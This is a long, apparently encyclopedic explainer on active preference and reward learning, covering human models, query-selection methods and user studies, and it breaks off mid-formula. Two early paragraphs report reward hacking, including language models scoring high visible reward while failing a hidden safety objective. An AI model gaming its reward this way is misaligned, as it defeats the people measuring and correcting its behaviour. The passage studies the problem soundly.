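# Active preference learning and active reward learning: asking people to compare, to rate or to demonstrate

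## The questions a learning system can ask a person

Active preference learning and active reward learning are machine learning methods for finding out what a person wants a system to do. In both, the system chooses which questions to ask the person. In active preference learning, it shows the person two or more candidate behaviours and asks which is better. In active reward learning, it asks the person to rate a behaviour with a number or to demonstrate the task, though some authors use the name more broadly. Much of the work comes from robotics, where the right behaviour often differs between owners. Language model training relies on closely related methods.

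Active preference learning and active reward learning both belong to reinforcement learning, in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour over many trials to collect more of it. A reward function sets the reward. In the standard setting, an engineer writes this function before training starts.

### Why people supply the reward function

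*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that clears plates from a kitchen table. Users may differ on how far it should stay from obstacles, how fast it should move and whether it should take precautions against dropping a plate. A written reward function has to assign a number to each of these preferences, and the right numbers vary between users. A reward function can be hard to write even when taste hardly matters. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) points out that engineers have devised many measures of how stable a robot's grasp is, yet grasps based on them turned out worse than grasps that people taught by guiding the robot's hand.

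Rewarding only success seldom works well, because an untrained agent rarely succeeds and so has little to learn from. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards for things that usually accompany success. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents trained this way that collected the smaller rewards but never reached the goal, and others that left a game early to avoid losing points. Researchers call this reward hacking. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the agent often optimises the objective exactly as written, which exposes the gap between what its designers wrote and what they meant.

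Reward hacking still occurs in current systems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests in text versions of small grid worlds, where the agent sees one score and the experimenters keep a second, hidden score for safety. Without any training on the task, frontier language models earned high visible reward while failing the hidden objective in several of these worlds. Reinforcement learning did not correct the failures in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

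Learning systems ask people questions mainly because someone who could never write a formula for good behaviour may still recognise good behaviour when they see it. In principle, the person could score every step the agent takes, but Kaufmann and colleagues consider this impractical because it takes too much effort, training has to wait for each score, and people find it hard to give numbers consistently. So the system asks a limited number of questions, fits a model to the answers, and uses the model to score everything else.

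People's answers do not address every kind of reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* separates cases where the score is flawed from cases where the agent exploits a bug or an omission in its training environment. The answers mainly help when the score is flawed. Relying on them also creates a risk of the agent learning to exploit errors in human judgement.

### A robot carrying coffee

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a seated person. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated nearly the same scene, with four factors that mattered to the task and four objects, including an apple, that did not. This example needs only two factors, the distance from the laptop and the distance from the person.

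One run of the arm from start to finish is a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states (where the joints and the cup are) and actions (how the arm moves next). For a language model the counterpart is a prompt and its response. A feature is a number computed from a trajectory. Let φ₁ be the cup's average distance from the laptop and φ₂ its average distance from the person, both in tens of centimetres. The reward function then gives each trajectory ξ a number:

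R(ξ) = w₁·φ₁(ξ) + w₂·φ₂(ξ)

The weights w₁ and w₂ express how much this user values ten more centimetres of distance from the laptop and from the person. The user has never written them down and probably could not. The reward model is the system's estimate of R. The policy is the rule that determines the arm's next movement in any state.

A weighted sum is a strong simplification. It counts the step from 10 to 20 centimetres exactly as much as the step from 90 to 100, although a laptop's owner would not value them equally. It also assumes that someone has listed the right features. Many systems use a neural network instead, but a weighted sum can be followed by hand.

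Let the user care a little more about the laptop, with w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.6, and take three trajectories:

| Trajectory | Distance from laptop | Distance from person | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, close to the laptop | 20 cm | 60 cm | 5.2 |
| B, close to the person | 50 cm | 30 cm | 5.8 |
| C, a detour | 40 cm | 60 cm | 6.8 |

The system can measure the distances, but it has no access to the last column and has to work out the weights from what the user tells it.

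### Once around the loop

The arm starts with a poor policy, makes some runs with it and stores the trajectories. The system then scores each question it could ask about them, using a formula called the acquisition function. A common choice is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward function. The system asks the user the best-scoring question, called the query, and adjusts the reward model to fit the answer. It then retrains the policy, using the reward model in place of a hand-written reward function. The arm makes new runs, and the cycle repeats.

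Asking all the questions at the start works poorly because an untrained policy's trajectories are nearly all bad, and a reward model trained only on bad trajectories has little basis for ranking good ones. The policy has to improve before there are good trajectories to ask about, so the system alternates between asking questions and training the policy. Kaufmann and colleagues note a drawback of alternating, which is that the policy trains towards a target that moves each time the reward model changes.

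Some systems skip steps. Merker and colleagues prepared 50,000 trajectories in advance and drew their queries from them, so they didn't need to retrain anything between questions.

### The same user, three questions

For a comparison, the system shows the user trajectories A and B and asks which is better. If the user picks B, the system stores the pair with a label marking B as preferred. Some systems show more than two trajectories at a time, and Bıyık and colleagues also let users answer "About Equal".

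For a rating, the system shows B alone and asks for a number from 0 to 10. The user answers 6, and the system records the trajectory and its rating as (B, 6).

For a demonstration, the system asks the user to move the cup across the table, by hand or with a controller, without showing them anything first. It records the sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), where s₀ is the starting state, a₀ is the action taken there, and so on until the cup is down. Suppose the user takes the detour, trajectory C.

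The questions also differ in how much the system can choose. In a comparison it chooses both trajectories, and in a rating it chooses the single trajectory to be rated. In a demonstration it can choose only the starting state, and the user decides on the route. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) defines a demonstration query as a choice of starting state.

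### Models of the person who answers

None of these records contains the weights. To get from an answer to the weights, the system needs a human model, an assumption about how likely each answer is for a person with a given reward function. Bayes' rule then turns the assumption around:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) · P(w)

P(w) is the probability the system assigned to the weights w before the question, P(answer | w) comes from the human model, and P(w | answer) is the new probability. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the system rescales the results so that they add up to one.

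**Comparisons.** The usual model is Bradley–Terry, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons of any sort:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(β·R(B)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

Here exp is the exponential function, R(A) and R(B) are the true rewards of the two trajectories, and β is a non-negative number that describes how reliably the person picks the better one. For a given β, the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. For the coffee user this difference is 0.6, so the user picks B in about 65% of cases with β = 1 and about 95% with β = 5.

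Suppose the system considers only two possible users, equally likely at first. The first has the weights above. The second has them swapped, 0.6 for the laptop and 0.8 for the person, and would lean towards A by the same margin as the first leans towards B. With β = 1, the answer "B" raises the probability of the first user from 50% to 65%. A second identical answer would raise it to 77%.

**Ratings.** The standard assumption, which Daniel and colleagues also make, is that the person reports the true reward plus some random error:

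y = R(ξ) + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

The number the person gives is y, and ε is the error. N(0, σ²) is the normal, or Gaussian, distribution with mean zero and variance σ². If σ is 1, about two thirds of the user's ratings for trajectory B will fall between 4.8 and 6.8, as the 6 does. The model assumes that ratings are too high as often as too low, and that errors are equally large for good and bad trajectories. In this simple form it also assumes that the user's scale from 0 to 10 lines up with the scale of R, which is a strong assumption.

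**Demonstrations.** Here the model treats the person as choosing one trajectory out of all those that were possible, with better ones exponentially more likely:

P(ξ) = exp(β·R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β·R(ξ′))

The sum Σ runs over every trajectory ξ′ that the person could have produced. This is the Boltzmann distribution from physics. If A, B and C were the only routes across the table, the user would demonstrate C with a probability of 64% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5.

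There are too many routes to add up, so programs approximate the sum. A more basic difficulty is that in a demonstration the system has to guess what else the person could have done, whereas in a comparison the alternatives are on the screen. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) bring many kinds of feedback under one formula of this type in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, and warn that a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. Ghosal and colleagues use a step-by-step version, in which the person chooses each action based on the current state and the rewards still to come. It suits tasks involving chance, where nobody can settle on a whole trajectory beforehand.

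### The rationality parameter

The β in the formulas for comparisons and demonstrations is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person answers at random and the system learns nothing. As β grows without limit, the person always gives the best answer available. The formulas contain only the product of β and the reward, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling both weights, and a value of β means little until someone has fixed a scale for the weights. Ratings have no β in this sense; σ does the corresponding work. (Daniel and colleagues confusingly write β for the variance of the rating noise, so a large β in their paper means an unreliable person.)

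Many programs leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does much more damage than underestimating it. The coffee example shows why. Suppose the laptop-minded user picks A by mistake. A system that assumes β = 1 lowers the probability of the correct weights from 50% to 35%, which a few more answers will repair, while a system that assumes β = 5 lowers it to 5%.

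β also need not be the same across formats. Steering a robot arm is harder than choosing the better of two films, so a person may do the first badly and the second well. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, because someone focused on the laptop during a demonstration may pay little attention to how close the cup comes to the person.

All three models assume that a fixed R underlies the answers, whatever the values of β and σ. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a true reward function may not exist where people's judgements are subjective and possibly inconsistent, as with beauty. The assumption seems harmless enough for distances from a laptop but is more doubtful for the tone of an essay.

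### What the names mean

Researchers do not agree on what "active reward learning" covers. Daniel and colleagues used the term in 2014 for a method that requests ratings, and the summary of the journal version, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015), describes the method as "actively querying a human expert for ratings". In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues put the term in the subtitle of a paper in which users only compare trajectories. In *IRL 6/8*, part of an online course on inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from demonstrated behaviour), RAISE (2019) titled a lesson "Querying the human: Active Reward Learning", without restricting the term to any format. Ghosal and colleagues also use it broadly, for a system that chooses between demonstrations, comparisons and having a person press the stop button.

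"Active preference learning" has had a more consistent meaning than "active reward learning". Merker and colleagues still used it in 2026 for comparisons that the system selects. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a similar problem in the wider field, where "preference-based reinforcement learning" and the later "reinforcement learning from human feedback" overlap so much that a well-known 2017 paper uses the older name but is now a standard reference for the newer one. Readers therefore have to check what the people in an experiment actually did, because a success reported for "active reward learning" may well have come from comparisons.

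Active reinforcement learning is easy to confuse with active reward learning because the two names share initials. In active reinforcement learning, as Krueger, Evans and colleagues define it in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to observe the reward at a fixed cost. It tries to maximise total reward minus total cost. The cost might represent an expensive medical test in a clinical trial. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) presents the idea as a way to save human labour, since nobody needs to supply a reward that the agent can already predict. In a newer variant, which *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) takes up, choosing to observe a reward does not guarantee that the agent sees it, and some rewards may stay hidden permanently.

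Which questions are worth asking depends on the system's aim. Krueger and colleagues point out that every game of chess begins from the same board, so an agent that aims only to maximize its own score should not use a query to learn what that position is worth, because the answer could not change any move. A system meant to learn the reward function itself, perhaps for use in another task, might still have reason to ask.

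From here on, active preference learning (APL) means learning from comparisons that the system selects, and active reward learning (ARL) means learning from ratings or demonstrations that the system requests. This definition of ARL is broader than Daniel and colleagues' and narrower than the 2019 course's. Active reinforcement learning is always written out.

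## The case for asking people to compare

Advocates of active preference learning argue that someone who can neither perform a task nor score it consistently can often still say which of two attempts went better. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had robot swarms in mind. The desired behaviour is that of the whole swarm, so nobody knows what reward to give a single robot or can demonstrate the behaviour by steering one. Their expert is "only able to judge and rank" what the robots do.

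Single machines raise the same difficulty. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) notes that most people would struggle to demonstrate aggressive driving manoeuvres or to control a robot arm with many joints, and that people also find it hard to say how much numerical reward an action deserves. Even an easy demonstration can fail to show what the person wants. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they did. A comparison avoids this problem because the person judges the car's driving directly.

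The disadvantage of asking for comparisons is that the machine has to produce every attempt itself, good or bad, and learns very little from each. Most work on active preference learning has therefore gone into choosing which pairs to show people.

### APRIL, step by step

In each round of APRIL (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning), the robot runs a new policy and the expert says whether the result beats the best trajectory so far. The robot then updates its model of the expert and searches for the next policy to show. It can choose only one side of each comparison, since the other is always the current best.

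The policy is a small neural network, and a slight change to one of its parameters may send the robot left instead of right at an obstacle. The parameters are therefore a poor guide to what the expert will like. APRIL instead groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes a trajectory by the fraction of time it spends in each. Nobody has to design features by hand. If **u** is this list of fractions, the expert's estimated utility is a weighted sum, much like the reward in the coffee example:

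J(**u**) = **w** · **u**

Each answer becomes a constraint on the weights **w**. If the expert preferred trajectory i to trajectory j, then **w** · **u**ᵢ should exceed **w** · **u**ⱼ by at least 1. The program finds the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints and allows violations at a price:

minimise F(**w**) = ½‖**w**‖² + C · Σ sₖ, subject to **w** · **u**ᵢ − **w** · **u**ⱼ ≥ 1 − sₖ for each answer k

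Here sₖ ≥ 0 is the amount by which answer k misses its margin, and C, set to 100 in the experiments, is the weight of the penalty for missing it. This is a support vector machine, a standard classification tool, adapted to rankings.

The obvious next step would be to show the expert whichever policy scores highest under these weights. But a cluster that no trajectory has visited yet has a weight of zero, so the robot would have no incentive to discover anything new. APRIL therefore considers all the weights that agree with the answers so far, a set known as the version space, and computes the expected utility of selection:

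EUS(**u**) = average over **w** in the version space of max(**w** · **u**, **w** · **u\***)

The best trajectory so far is **u\***. The maximum appears because the expert will keep the better of **u\*** and the new trajectory, so showing a new one is worthwhile if it would be clearly better than **u\*** under some of the weights that are still possible.

The coffee example illustrates this. Its two users are equally likely, and the first is more concerned about the laptop and the second about the person. If A is the best trajectory so far, it is worth 5.2 to the first user and 6.0 to the second, while B is worth 5.8 and 5.4. If they compared A with B, the first user would keep B and the second would keep A, for an average of 5.9. The detour C is worth 6.8 and 7.2, so both users would keep it over A, for an average of 7.0. APRIL would therefore show C rather than B.

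With thousands of possible weight vectors in many dimensions, nobody can compute this average exactly, and APRIL makes two approximations. A new trajectory splits the version space into the weights under which it wins and the weights under which it loses. APRIL represents each part by a single vector, **w**⁺ or **w**⁻, which it finds by solving the problem above again with the imagined answer added. It then needs to know how probable each part is, and uses 1/F as a stand-in, because a large F means that the imagined answer fits badly with the earlier ones. The approximate score is the average, over runs of the new policy, of

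(1/F(**w**⁺)) · **w**⁺ · **u** + (1/F(**w**⁻)) · **w**⁻ · **u\***

Akrour and colleagues first checked the approximation on an artificial problem with 1,000 random points in 10 to 100 dimensions. It stayed close to an estimate of the true score that took much more computation, though random selection caught up as the number of dimensions grew.

They then compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on two standard problems, averaging over 101 runs. In the mountain car problem, a car has to reach the top of a hill. In the cancer problem, the policy sets a drug dose over twelve months to limit both the tumour and the drug's toxicity. A simulated expert preferred the car that reached the top soonest, or came closest, and the patient with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. APRIL matched IRL after about 15 rankings on both problems. IRL needed about seven rounds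 for the car and two for the cancer treatment, but it began with an expert trajectory, which APRIL never received. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, did not catch up on either problem.

The result is strong because fifteen yes-or-no answers provide very little information compared with a full expert trajectory. Its weakness is that the expert was simulated and never made a mistake. In the cancer problem, the experimenters added noise to the patient's condition but not to the rankings, and they listed robustness to noisy rankings as future work.

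### Volume removal

APRIL assumes that some weight vector agrees with every answer. This assumption soon fails with real people, and the alternative is the Bayesian updating described in the previous section. In practice, the program keeps a set of sampled weight vectors, with more of them where the probability is higher.

Sadigh and colleagues chose questions for such a system by volume removal. An answer q multiplies the probability of each **w** by P(q | **w**), the chance that a person with those weights would give it. Before rescaling, the results add up to less than one, and the amount lost is the volume that the answer removes. The system asks the question with the largest expected loss, which works out as

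V = 1 − Σ P(q)²

where P(q) is the probability of answer q averaged over the system's current belief, and the sum runs over the possible answers. For two options V is at most 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 when the system considers both answers equally likely. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of questions their method needs. In a simulated driving task it reached the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or could not construct new ones.

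Splitting the possibilities evenly is riskier with people than in a guessing game, where it works well because the answers are always true. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) interprets many Bayesian methods of this kind as cutting away parts of a hypothesis space, and reports that they are highly vulnerable to false answers because they have no built-in protection.

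In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues identified a further flaw in volume removal. A system may consider both answers equally likely for two reasons. Some candidate weights may predict that the person will prefer one trajectory while others predict the opposite, or all of them may predict that the person will have to guess. In the second case, either answer halves the probability of every candidate, and rescaling restores the original belief. The system has learned nothing, even though the volume removed is the maximum possible. A question offering two identical trajectories therefore always gets the top score. Bıyık and colleagues prove this and remark that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question tends to get stuck on some other, more useful one.

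Near-identical options also cause problems. Suppose the plate-clearing robot is learning how fast to move, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be the one the user prefers. Volume removal might have it offer 4.9 and 5.1 because the answer would cut the range in half, but no user could tell those speeds apart.

### Information gain

Their replacement is information gain, which can be written in terms of the answer:

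I = H(q) − E[H(q | **w**)]

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for a coin flip and about 0.47 bits for a 90–10 chance. H(q) is the system's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second term is the person's uncertainty when answering, averaged over the candidate weights. A question is good when the person can answer it confidently but the system cannot predict the answer.

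Take two equally likely hypotheses about the user and three possible pairs of trajectories:

| Chance of choosing the first option | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% under one hypothesis, 10% under the other | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| 50% under both | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% under both | 0.18 | 0 |

For the first pair, H(q) is 1 bit, because the two predictions average to 50%. Whichever hypothesis is true, the user's own uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Bayes' rule gives the same number, because either answer raises one hypothesis from 50% to 90%, which reduces our uncertainty about which hypothesis is true from 1 bit to 0.47. For the second pair, both terms equal 1 bit and the gain is zero, though volume removal ranks this pair as highly as the first. If people never made mistakes, the second term would be zero and both scores would favour an even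 split, so the whole advantage of information gain comes from taking human error into account.

In the coffee example, comparing A with B yields only 0.06 bits if the user's rationality parameter β is 1, and 0.72 bits if it is 5. Comparing A with C yields less than 0.01 bits in either case, since both possible users prefer C. APRIL would have shown C. Akrour and colleagues say that they want a competent policy and treat an accurate utility as a means to it, so this choice fits their goal. Information gain suits a system meant to learn the reward function itself.

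To compute the gain, the program draws M weight vectors from its current belief and evaluates, for each candidate question,

I ≈ (1/M) · Σ_q Σ_**w** P(q | **w**) · log₂[ M · P(q | **w**) / Σ_**w′** P(q | **w′**) ]

This takes about as much computation as volume removal. The program chooses one question at a time without planning ahead. Bıyık and colleagues show that, ignoring sampling error and with a finite set of possible questions, a sequence chosen this way provides at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence if it is three times as long.

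They also derive a rule for when to stop. The rule assigns each question a penalty, such as for the user's time, in the same units as the information. The system should stop once no remaining question is expected to provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. If no single question is worth asking now, no series of questions is either, because their joint information is never greater than the sum of what each would provide if asked immediately.

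In simulations of four robotics and driving tasks, with 100 artificial users, information gain learned faster than volume removal and drew fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both methods on people, 15 with two simulated tasks and 12 with a real Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulated tasks, they could also tell the options apart more often with information gain, and they preferred the final trajectory it produced.

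The groups are small, and the study compares two ways of choosing questions with each other, which does not show whether choosing questions beats asking them at random. The method also depends on its human model, because the questions it picks as easy will be easy only if the model is right about what people find easy. Bıyık and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation.

### Asking about a single action

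All these methods show the person complete trajectories, and the robot usually changes its behaviour only after a separate round of training. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), the robot instead asks about its next action during the run. For example, a car stuck behind a slower one and unable to move left asks the driver whether to slow down or to pull right and overtake, then acts on the answer at once.

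The robot can do this because it does most of its learning before deployment. It trains on a family of tasks, such as driving for people with different preferences about speed and lanes. For each task it learns a function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Once deployed, it only has to work out which task it faces.

It decides when to ask by the expected value of information, the improvement it expects in the value of its own next choice:

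EVOI = E[ max over a of E[Q(s, a) | answer] ] − max over a of E[Q(s, a)]

The outer expectation in the first term averages over the possible answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overtaking is worth 10 to an aggressive driver and 2 to a cautious one, while slowing down is worth 4 to the aggressive driver and 8 to the cautious one. If both types are equally likely, each action is worth 6 on average. With a reliable answer, the car would overtake for the aggressive driver and slow down for the cautious one, which is worth 9 on average, so the question is worth 3. The car asks the question when this value exceeds a threshold that the designer sets. On an empty road, where both types of driver want the same thing, the question is worth nothing, no matter how unsure the car is about which type the driver is.

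Myers and colleagues tested this with 22 people in a driving simulation. They compared it with a car that asked at random moments and a car that asked when it was uncertain how good its best action was.

| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Same question on consecutive steps | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
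| "Asked at the important decision points" (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The uncertain car mostly repeated itself. Participants rated the new method above random asking on every statement in the questionnaire, but its lead over the uncertain car was statistically significant only for the timing of the questions.

All three cars used questions about single actions, so the study does not show whether these are better than questions about whole trajectories. A trade-off seems likely. An answer about an action takes effect immediately, but the person has to foresee where the action will lead. The human model assumes that people judge an action by Q, which includes everything that happens afterwards. With a complete trajectory, the person can see the consequences on the screen. Myers and colleagues point out that small movements of a many-jointed arm are hard to compare, and that in city traffic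 an answer may come too late.

### Beyond weighted sums

The reward has so far mostly been a weighted sum of features, which keeps the system's uncertainty manageable because it has only a few weights to learn. But such a reward can only rise or fall steadily as each feature increases. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues built a mini-golf task to show this limitation. A Fetch robot hits a ball towards eight targets, and the only features are the speed and angle of the shot. A weighted sum of the two is always greatest at an extreme, so it cannot represent a user's preference for a target in the middle.

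Their alternative is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. It assigns every trajectory an expected reward and a variance, and every pair of trajectories a covariance, which is larger the more similar their features are. If the user prefers one shot to another, the estimates for similar shots change too, while the variance stays high for shots unlike any the user has been asked about. The exact belief after a comparison is no longer Gaussian, so the program replaces it with the Gaussian that best fits around its peak, which is called the Laplace approximation.

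Information gain carries over. The system's uncertainty about an answer is that of a coin with probability

P(first preferred) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2σ² + g) )

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the expected rewards of the two trajectories, σ describes the person's error, g is the variance of the difference between the two rewards, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. From this uncertainty the program subtracts the part that is due to the person's error alone. The best pairs have similar expected rewards and a large g, meaning that the system does not know which is better but suspects that the gap may be wide. Two identical trajectories have a g of zero, and their information gain is zero as well.

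Ten people taught the robot, answering 15 questions for each of three methods. The Gaussian process with chosen questions predicted 74% of their answers to further random questions. A weighted sum with chosen questions and a Gaussian process with random questions each predicted 62%. When the robot showed the best shot it had learned, people rated the Gaussian process with chosen questions 6.9 out of 9, the one with random questions 5.1, and the weighted sum 3.4. The weighted sum's low rating suggests that choosing good questions helps little if the model cannot represent what people want. However, Gaussian processes need a lot of computation when there are many features.

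Neural networks can cope with many features, but they have too many parameters for this kind of bookkeeping. Even a small network with two layers of 64 units has several thousand, and a table of how the uncertainty about each relates to the uncertainty about every other would have tens of millions of entries. The usual substitute is to train several networks and ask about the pairs on which they disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track the uncertainty directly, but only in 200 dimensions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, works as follows:

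1. It trains the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons and saves 200 snapshots of the parameters along the way.
2. From the snapshots it extracts the directions in which the parameters varied most. Any network it considers from then on has the form θ = A**z** + θ\*, where θ\* is the last snapshot, the matrix A holds the directions and **z** is a list of 200 numbers.
3. It describes its belief about **z** by a mean and a table of covariances, and updates both after each answer with an extended Kalman filter. Engineers use such filters to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is **z** and the measurement is the person's answer.
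4. It draws 100 versions of **z** from this belief, turns each into a full network and uses them to compute the information gain of possible questions.

The update in the third step moves the mean in proportion to the prediction error:

new mean = old mean + K · (answer − predicted probability)

The gain K is larger when the system is more uncertain. After each answer the covariances shrink, and the filter doesn't need to reprocess earlier answers. This makes it about five times as fast as training five separate networks, and over forty times as fast as a more exact sampling method, which predicted preferences about as well as the filter did.

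PreferenceEKF's main advantage so far is speed. On 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions each, it predicted preferences as well as or better than four rival methods. On the task used to test calibration, its stated probabilities were also among the most accurate. But the questions it chose were not reliably better than random ones, statistically, and policies trained on its reward models performed about as well as those trained on the rivals' models. Nearly all the labels were simulated, with 5 to 15% of them wrong. Zhou and Biyik also used labels from real crowdworkers, which no method predicted well. They suspect that the workers wanted different things, which a belief with a single peak cannot represent.

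### One bit at most

The standard objection to comparisons is that each answer gives at most one bit of information. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call preference-based learning very inefficient because it uses binary answers to learn a continuous function of many dimensions. Rough arithmetic supports them. Estimating ten weights, each to within a tenth of its range, takes about 33 bits. That requires at least 34 comparisons if every pair is perfectly chosen and every answer is correct, or about 63 if each answer gives 0.53 bits, as in the worked example.

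One reply is to use information gain to choose better pairs. This can bring the information from each question closer to one bit, but never above it. A second reply is that the robot may not need precise weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) simulated drivers whose preferences depended on ten features. After 20 well-chosen comparisons, the estimated weights had an alignment of only 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Yet the trajectory that was best under those weights earned 97% of the greatest possible reward.

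An answer can carry more information if the person compares more than two trajectories. Picking the best of four can give up to 2 bits, and ranking all four can give up to 4.6, because there are 24 possible orders. But the person has to watch and remember four trajectories instead of two, so the bits per minute may not improve.

Wilde and colleagues keep to two trajectories and replace the choice with a slider, which runs from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. They model its position as the difference in reward divided by a personal scale:

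ψ = (R(B) − R(A)) / (α · δ), cut off at −1 and 1

Here δ is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories for this user, and α is the fraction of δ at which the user pushes the slider all the way. The system knows neither in advance. It estimates α along with the weights and calculates δ from the weights. In the coffee example, R(B) − R(A) equals 3(w₁ − w₂). A plain answer of "B" reveals only that w₁ is greater than w₂, which leaves half the plane of possible weights. A slider position of 0.3, if it were exact, would mean that 3(w₁ − w₂) = 0.3·α·δ, which confines the weights to a line. With steps of 0.1 the slider has 21 positions, so one answer can give at most 4.4 bits of information.

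In the driving simulation, the slider improved alignment after 20 questions compared with a format that already allowed "About Equal" as an answer. Alignment rose from 0.77 to 0.86 when questions were chosen for information gain, and from 0.64 to 0.75 when they were chosen at random. Random questions with a slider thus did nearly as well as questions chosen for information gain without one.

Wilde and colleagues also ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, who taught a Fetch robot to serve a drink. Reward models trained on slider answers predicted the participants' later answers better than those trained on plain choices, whether the questions were random or chosen. But people placed the slider much less precisely than the simulated drivers. Based on pilot trials, the experimenters assumed an error of 0.35 on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.1 in the simulation. Participants found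 the plain choice slightly but consistently easier, and did not consider the slider more expressive. Their ratings of the robot's final trajectories did not differ significantly between the two formats.

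## The case for asking people for a number

With a slider, the person still has to watch two trajectories. Daniel and colleagues had already proposed in 2014 showing the person one trajectory at a time and asking for a number. They argued that a comparison uses only a small part of what a person could tell the robot.

### How much a number can convey

Daniel and colleagues note that a comparison provides at most one bit, and contrast this with a 1956 review by the psychologist George Miller of experiments on how many stimuli people can tell apart. For stimuli that vary in a single respect, such as the pitch of a tone, Miller put human capacity between 1.6 and 3.9 bits, which is enough to distinguish about 3 to 15 levels. The capacity is higher when stimuli vary in several respects, as a robot's movements do.

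Numbers also show how strong a preference is. If one person rates two trajectories 6 and 7, and another rates them 2 and 9, the second person has a stronger preference, but both would give the same answer in a comparison.

Daniel and colleagues grant that people are better at relative judgements than at absolute ones, and that earlier studies found a lot of noise in people's ratings. They therefore model the noise explicitly, as in the rating formula given earlier, and have the program estimate its size from the ratings.

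Whether a noisy rating still provides more than one bit depends on how large the error is. Suppose the system's uncertainty about a trajectory's reward follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the person's error has standard deviation σ. One rating then provides this much information about the reward:

I = ½ · log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

With s = 2 and σ = 1, a rating gives 1.16 bits. If the person is twice as imprecise (σ = 2), it gives only 0.5 bits, less than a good comparison can give. A rating gives more than one bit only if s is more than about 1.7 times σ. Miller's figures come from simple stimuli, so we can't use them to determine how large σ is when people judge a robot arm.

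### Deciding when to ask

In each round, the robot makes a batch of attempts with its current policy and reduces every trajectory to an outcome, a short list of numbers such as the forces at its fingertips. A Gaussian process, which Bıyık and colleagues later used for comparisons, predicts a reward for each outcome along with a standard deviation. The robot then uses relative entropy policy search to adjust its policy towards the movements with the highest predicted rewards. This method limits how far the policy can move in one round, so earlier ratings stay relevant.

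Predicting rewards from outcomes keeps the problem small. In one simulation the policy had 100 parameters, while an outcome consisted of five numbers. When Daniel and colleagues tried to predict the reward directly from the policy parameters, the robot had not found a good solution after 50 ratings. The drawback of using outcomes is that the robot can only request ratings for those it has already produced, because the movements that would produce others are unknown.

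To pick a candidate from its past attempts, the robot uses one of four acquisition functions from the literature on Bayesian optimisation, which studies how to find the maximum of an unknown function with few measurements:

- Probability of improvement is the chance that an outcome is better than the best one rated so far.
- Expected improvement also takes into account how much better it might be.
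- The upper confidence bound is the predicted reward plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
- GP-Hedge chooses among the other three at random, favouring those whose earlier picks had high predicted rewards.

All four favour outcomes that may be very good, whereas information gain does not depend on whether a trajectory is good or bad. The robot needs an accurate reward model mainly for the trajectories its policy is moving towards.

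The robot does not always ask about the winning candidate. If the person has already rated it, the robot asks nothing more in that round. Otherwise it asks only if

s(o) / σ > λ

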